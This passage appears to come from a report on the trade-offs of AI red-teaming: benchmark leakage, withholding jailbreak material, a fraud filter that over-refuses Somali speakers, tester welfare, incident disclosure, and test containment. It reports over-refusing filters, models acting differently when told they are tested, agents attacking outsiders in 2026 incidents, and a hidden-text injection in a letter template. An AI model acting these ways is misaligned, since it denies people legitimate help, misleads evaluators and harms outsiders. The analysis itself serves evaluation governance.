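Test items create a different problem, because a developer who trains on them, deliberately or not, will get a better score without a better system. This applies even to items that are no use to a fraudster, such as a harmless question in Somali. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, the ranking of the models changed.

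Safety filters also show signs of overfitting to public test data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones used professional pretexts to disguise their purpose. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector that scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen examples, though the two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

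Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, showed their most sensitive material only to authorised reviewers. They withheld the attack prompts and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers training on them. They published the scoring rubric, the judge's error rates and overall results for eight open-weight models. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent on plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. The one outside review they describe came from a member organisation of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, so it is weaker than a review by somebody with no connection to the consortium.

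They also withheld each model's results by type of harm, because they could not yet calculate proper margins of error. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish more than averages across models. They plan to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation once they can state the margins, because child-safety experts told them these results would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

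| | Full publication | Delayed publication | Disclosure only to auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check the result** | Anyone | Anyone, after the delay | Only the people whom the tester admits |
| **What attackers gain** | Working attacks on systems that are still vulnerable | Attacks that fail on repaired systems but may work on others | Little, unless somebody leaks the material |
| **Training to the test** | Possible from the first day | Possible after release, so testers need new items | Difficult while the items stay private |
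| **Best use** | Methods, harm criteria, error rates | Attacks on flaws that developers can fix; used test questions | Attacks with catastrophic uses or no known fix |

The benefits agency can treat its attacks and its harmless questions differently. If its red team finds a letter template with hidden text that fools the assistant, the agency should send the template to the model's supplier at once and warn the public that uploaded letters can carry hidden instructions. It can publish the template 90 days after the fix. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a similar arrangement, but warn that even a description may teach the technique. In the game, players rarely copied attacks that had narrowly failed, but they used variants of them about as often as variants of successful attacks.

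The agency can publish its harmless questions after each round and write new ones for the next. MLCommons does something similar for its main safety benchmark, dividing more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official set.

When an attack has no known fix, no timetable resolves the conflict. If researchers wait for a fix before publishing, they may never publish, and other organisations remain unaware of the danger. Sharing the attack with a trusted circle protects its members first. Mosk found a similar imbalance in access to the model itself. Independent researchers shifted their efforts towards firms without access, but those firms still lacked the tool that had helped their competitors find many flaws.

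### Fairness against safety: one language or four

If the agency can afford to have lawyers check 2,000 answers about appeal deadlines, it could ask all the questions in English, or 500 in each of its four languages. The table uses the limits for clean results and the sample sizes for group gaps given earlier.

| | 2,000 in English | 500 in each language |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest error rate compatible with a clean result** | 0.15% in English; no limit in Polish, Urdu or Somali | 0.6% in each language |
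| **Gap of 5% against 10%** | Cannot detect it | Can detect it (needs 435 per language) |
| **Gap of 1% against 2%** | Cannot detect it | Would probably miss it (needs 2,319 per language) |

There is a serious argument for testing one language properly. If the agency uses all its questions to test English, it can show that the assistant meets its limit of 0.2 per cent for most users, but if it splits them between languages, it can't show this for any language.

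But splitting weakens the result less than the table suggests. If all four sets are free of errors, the four error rates add up to less than about 0.6 per cent, so their average is below about 0.15 per cent. This is the same limit as before, but it applies to the average of four languages instead of to English alone.

Even a manager who cares only about the total number of errors has a reason to split the test between languages. Suppose 85 per cent of claimants' questions are in English. If the agency tests only in English and finds no errors, it has no evidence about the other 15 per cent, so the overall error rate could be as high as about 15.1 per cent. If a split test finds no errors, the rate could be at most about 0.51 per cent. Nobody expects the assistant to get every deadline wrong in Polish, but a test in English doesn't rule that out.

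More money would remove most of this conflict. Meeting the 0.2 per cent standard in every language would take about 1,500 clean answers in each, or 4,000 more answers in total. If a lawyer who reads the language needs three minutes per answer, checking the extra answers would take 200 hours. Detecting a difference between 1 and 2 per cent would take 9,276 answers in total, or about 364 hours more than the original budget. The agency could also open the service in each language as it passes, though Somali speakers shouldn't always be last.

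Better design also helps, because the same harmless question can test for both a wrong deadline and a false refusal, so the agency doesn't need separate budgets for the two. But a refused question provides no evidence about deadlines. If the assistant refuses 19 per cent of 500 Somali questions, only 405 answers remain, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.6 to 0.74 per cent.

For very rare harms, extra money soon stops helping. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 in each of the four languages, the agency would need about 1.2 million trials without a failure. It has to decide where to test first, and any choice leaves some people less protected.

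### Fairness against safety: a stricter filter

A filter can reduce total harm and still treat one group worse. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 harmless questions a year, 5,000 of them in Somali, and wrongly refuses 3 per cent in every language. A stricter fraud filter would prevent 40 more frauds a year, but it would raise the false refusal rate in Somali to 19 per cent and leave the other languages unchanged. Somali speakers would receive 800 more false refusals a year, while the overall rate would rise only from 3 to 3.8 per cent.

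If one fraud does more than 20 times as much harm as one false refusal, the stricter filter reduces total harm. Fraud can empty a bank account, so this is quite possible. But Somali speakers bear all the harm from the extra false refusals, even though the filter protects everyone.

The Nuffield Foundation lists theories of fairness that lead to different decisions here. Someone who wants to maximise overall benefit would accept the filter, while someone who wants equal outcomes would reject it. Someone who prioritises the worst-off group would ask how many of the 40 frauds had Somali victims. The foundation cautions against settling such choices by cost-benefit analysis alone, since measuring a refusal and a fraud on the same scale already requires a controversial value judgement. It recommends public deliberation, so that people disadvantaged by a decision can at least see that the process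 was legitimate.

Developers have a motive to build filters like this, because a system that refuses anything suspicious scores well against attacks. In the MLCommons test, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have been reacting to the style of a jailbreak rather than its content. Such a model might also refuse harmless requests written in an unusual style. Maple and colleagues also suggest other explanations, including errors by the judge, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

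The agency has a third option: it could have a Somali-speaking adviser call within one working day of each refusal in Somali. At a refusal rate of 19 per cent, that would mean 950 calls a year, or about 240 hours if each takes 15 minutes. The agency would have to hire an adviser or pay a contractor. Meanwhile, it could collect harmless Somali questions to retrain the filter.

Retraining the filter may narrow the gap between languages without closing it. The agency could then make the filter more lenient in Somali, but fraudsters would learn to write in Somali. As long as the filter makes more mistakes in one language, the agency has to choose between more false refusals in that language and a weak point that anyone can exploit.

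### Inclusion against tester welfare

As STAR and PLACES suggested, people who experience a kind of harm often recognise forms of it that others miss. Excluding these people to protect them also takes away a decision they may prefer to make for themselves.

But the testing that brings this benefit also harms the testers, who already suffer from the abuse. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study of stereotypes reported much more distress after at most 45 minutes of testing. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, treats exposure to upsetting material as an inherent limitation of red teaming. If a developer can make a safer product only by repeatedly hurting members of a minority, it's fair to ask why they should bear that harm.

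Much of the conflict disappears if the agency splits participation into separate jobs. Somali speakers can help write the threat model and the harm criteria without reading any abuse. In an example from Ofcom, a platform can ask civil society groups how children tend to come across pornography before it tests a chatbot, and adult testers can then write the prompts.

People have to read a response to judge it, but not everyone has to read every response. Suppose the red team has collected 1,000 responses that may contain insults, and outside raters flag 100 of them. Somali raters could read those 100 and a random 100 of the other 900, which cuts their exposure by four fifths. If they object to 5 of the unflagged responses, the outside raters have probably missed about 45 in all, and Somali raters should read more.

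Attacking the system is probably the job that people most need protection from. In STAR, testers were no more successful when their attacks targeted their own group, so using insiders may help little. But an interview beforehand would miss ideas that occur to people only during their conversation with the system, as some did to the *jibangdae* graduates. The agency should let people volunteer for this work, on the terms set out earlier for testers, but should not require it of anyone who wants to take part in something else.

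Extra money can pay for shorter sessions and counselling, but it won't quickly increase the number of Somali speakers who know benefits law. If there are only three, they will do most of the work. Higher pay is fairer to them, but it also makes it harder for someone who is short of money to refuse.

Sometimes the law settles the conflict. Ofcom noted in 2024 that UK law made it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, so companies couldn't directly test whether a model would produce it. The ban protected testers and prevented more of the material from being created, but it also made the danger harder to measure.

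### Accountability against candour

Penalties give an organisation a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to report incidents. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes two business professors on this problem. Timothy Laseter wants rules to encourage rapid disclosure above all, and fears that companies will hide faults if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which a company may know about a defect that customers and regulators can't see. He thinks companies need incentives to disclose problems and credible consequences if they don't.

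These are expert opinions rather than research findings, but a simple calculation shows how the two views fit together. Let *R* be the cost of reporting a fault, *C* the penalty for concealing it and *d* the chance that somebody discovers the concealment. A company that cares only about money will report if

*R* < *d* × *C*.

Suppose reporting would cost a company $200,000 and the penalty for concealment is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, concealment has an expected cost of $100,000, so the company stays silent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected cost is $300,000, so it reports. A government can encourage reporting through milder treatment of those who report, higher penalties for those who don't, or better detection. Better detection has the advantage of not requiring leniency towards negligence. Secure logs, protection for employees who speak out and a contact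 point for victims all make discovery more likely.

The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on whether companies disclose voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, whereas Anthropic disclosed attacks that at least two of the victims hadn't noticed. Disclosure also had political consequences. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in support. Other developers may have concluded that disclosure is risky, though the bill was a response to the attack as well as the announcement.

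Older industries have tried several reporting systems. In cybersecurity, according to research that Maple and colleagues cite, voluntary disclosures are often incomplete, and formal reporting rules can make them more specific and useful. In US aviation, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The number of reports can't prove that this works, since more reports could mean more candour or more mistakes. The scheme protects individual pilots, and a company with shareholders and lawyers may respond differently to immunity.

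| | What it encourages | How it can fail | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blameless review:** staff explain what happened without punishment for honest mistakes | Detailed accounts of causes, such as a misunderstood alert | The organisation keeps the findings to itself | Inside the organisation, after every incident and near miss |
| **Mandatory reporting:** the law requires a report by a deadline | Notice to regulators and victims, whether or not the company wants to give it | Lawyers write the minimum, and nobody reports what nobody noticed | Contact with outside systems; exposed personal data |
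| **Limited immunity:** a prompt, complete report reduces or removes a fine | Reports of faults that nobody else would have found | Careless companies treat it as cheap insurance | Unintentional faults, with a cap on repeated use |

Legal accountability and blameless review can work together. The law could require organisations to file a brief report of the facts within days of an incident, and exempt them from fines if they also give investigators their full records. This immunity shouldn't cover deleted logs, late reports or faults the organisation already knew about. Nor should it cancel compensation, because victims need the money however honest the organisation has been. Staff should not be disciplined for their own mistakes that they describe in a blameless review.

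OpenAI's missed alert of 27 June shows a conflict that these rules leave unsettled. Investigators need the on-call staff to explain frankly why they thought the test could continue. The same explanation may also show whether their managers were negligent, which the public has an interest in knowing. Nobody can know in advance whether an investigator will call a mistake honest or negligent, so even a well-drafted promise of immunity will leave some people afraid to talk.

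### Realism against containment

Testing a model with its safeguards off can reveal what it is able to do, which matters if an attacker might later get past those safeguards. Ofcom points out that red teaming often happens in a controlled environment that doesn't match real use. A network of invented companies is one such environment. Connecting the model to the real internet makes the test more realistic, but what the model does there can hurt outsiders who haven't agreed to take that risk.

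Removing the safeguards and opening the network are separate choices, and they are most dangerous in combination.

| | Isolated network | Real internet |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | Checks the filters at little risk | Shows how the released product behaves; filters still protect outsiders |
| **Safeguards off** | Shows what the model can do; outsiders depend on the isolation | Shows what an attacker could do with an unfiltered model; outsiders depend on the model's own restraint |

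The agents in the 2026 incidents all ended up in the bottom right-hand cell, though only AISI had chosen to put them there.

An evaluator can avoid giving a model without safeguards an open internet connection by running two tests, one without safeguards in isolation and one with safeguards and a restricted connection. A copy of the relevant part of the internet, with imitation software libraries and invented maintainers, would make the isolated test more realistic. Such copies take time and money to build, so in practice evaluators still face a dilemma between realism and safety. Even together, the two tests wouldn't show how a model without safeguards behaves among real people. An evaluator can't find that out without putting those people at risk, and shouldn't try to with a model as capable as Mythos 5.

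Honesty with the model can also conflict with realistic testing. A model that is told it is being tested may behave unusually well. Hiding the test may give a more realistic result, but false instructions, such as the claim that Anthropic's models had no internet access, can do damage.

Testers can avoid lying without announcing the test. The instructions should truthfully state which systems the agent may touch and leave out the purpose. Testers can measure the effect of an announcement by adding one to a random half of the runs. With 500 runs in each half, the comparison could detect a change in the rate of unsafe actions from 5 to 10 per cent, but it can't show how a model behaves outside tests if the model recognises every test anyway.

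If the agency's advisers know that a fraud report is part of a drill, the drill won't show whether they would notice a real one. If nobody knows, an adviser might call the police or freeze a real claimant's payment. The agency can tell all staff that drills will take place during the year, and give two senior people the date and the authority to stop the drill. Other staff won't know the date, but they will know what they have agreed to. Because claimants haven't agreed to take part, a drill should use invented claimants and accounts.

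### Recording a trade-off

When a conflict remains after a search for better options, somebody has to decide who will be left worse off. Whoever decides should keep a record that a critic can use. Data protection regulators have worked out much of what that record needs. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires organisations to assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* tells them to document the method and reasons behind any trade-off, and the less risky alternatives they considered and rejected. They should also record the views of the people affected, or a good reason for not asking, and the risk that remains.

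Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* adds independent approval, an explanation to the people affected and regular review. The audit toolkit in the ICO's *Data protection by design* also suggests setting milestones and review dates. This guidance concerns personal data, but its requirements suit a red team's trade-offs equally well.

The agency could follow these steps:

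1. Describe the conflict, and estimate what it would cost to remove it.
2. List the options, including delay and leaving things as they are.
3. Count the gains and losses of each option for each group.
4. Ask the people who would lose, or their representatives.
5. Have a named person decide, and someone outside the product team approve.
6. Set a date for review, and list the events that would bring it forward.

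Here is how the record might look for the stricter fraud filter:

| Entry | What the agency writes | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict** | The filter prevents fraud but refuses more harmless questions in Somali. Retraining it would take about six months. | Ask the supplier whether six months is realistic |
| **Options** | Keep the old filter; adopt the new one; adopt it with calls from a Somali-speaking adviser; wait for retraining | Compare the date of the cost estimates with the date of the decision |
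| **Who gains and who bears the cost** | 40 fewer frauds a year, among all claimants; 800 more false refusals, all in Somali | Recalculate the rates from the run records in each language |
| **Views of those affected** | Two Somali community groups accept the filter with calls for six months, but object to anything longer | Ask the groups whether this is what they said |
| **Decision** | The head of fraud prevention chose the filter with calls. The agency's equality officer approved it on 4 May. | Confirm that the officer had the power to refuse |
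| **Remaining harm** | Claimants wait up to a day for a call, and some will give up | Count the calls that claimants missed or never received |
| **Review** | 4 November, or earlier if more than one call in ten is late or the supplier changes the model | Look for a dated review and a new decision |

The ICO suggests that organisations may want two versions of an assessment, one for specialists and one in plainer language. The agency could publish the plain version in Somali, leaving out any detail that would help a fraudster get past the filter.

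The record should also state what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the old filter returns automatically on 4 November, the head of fraud prevention has to argue for keeping the new one. If it doesn't, a temporary burden could become permanent because nobody had time to review it, and Somali speakers would have to persuade the agency to reconsider it.
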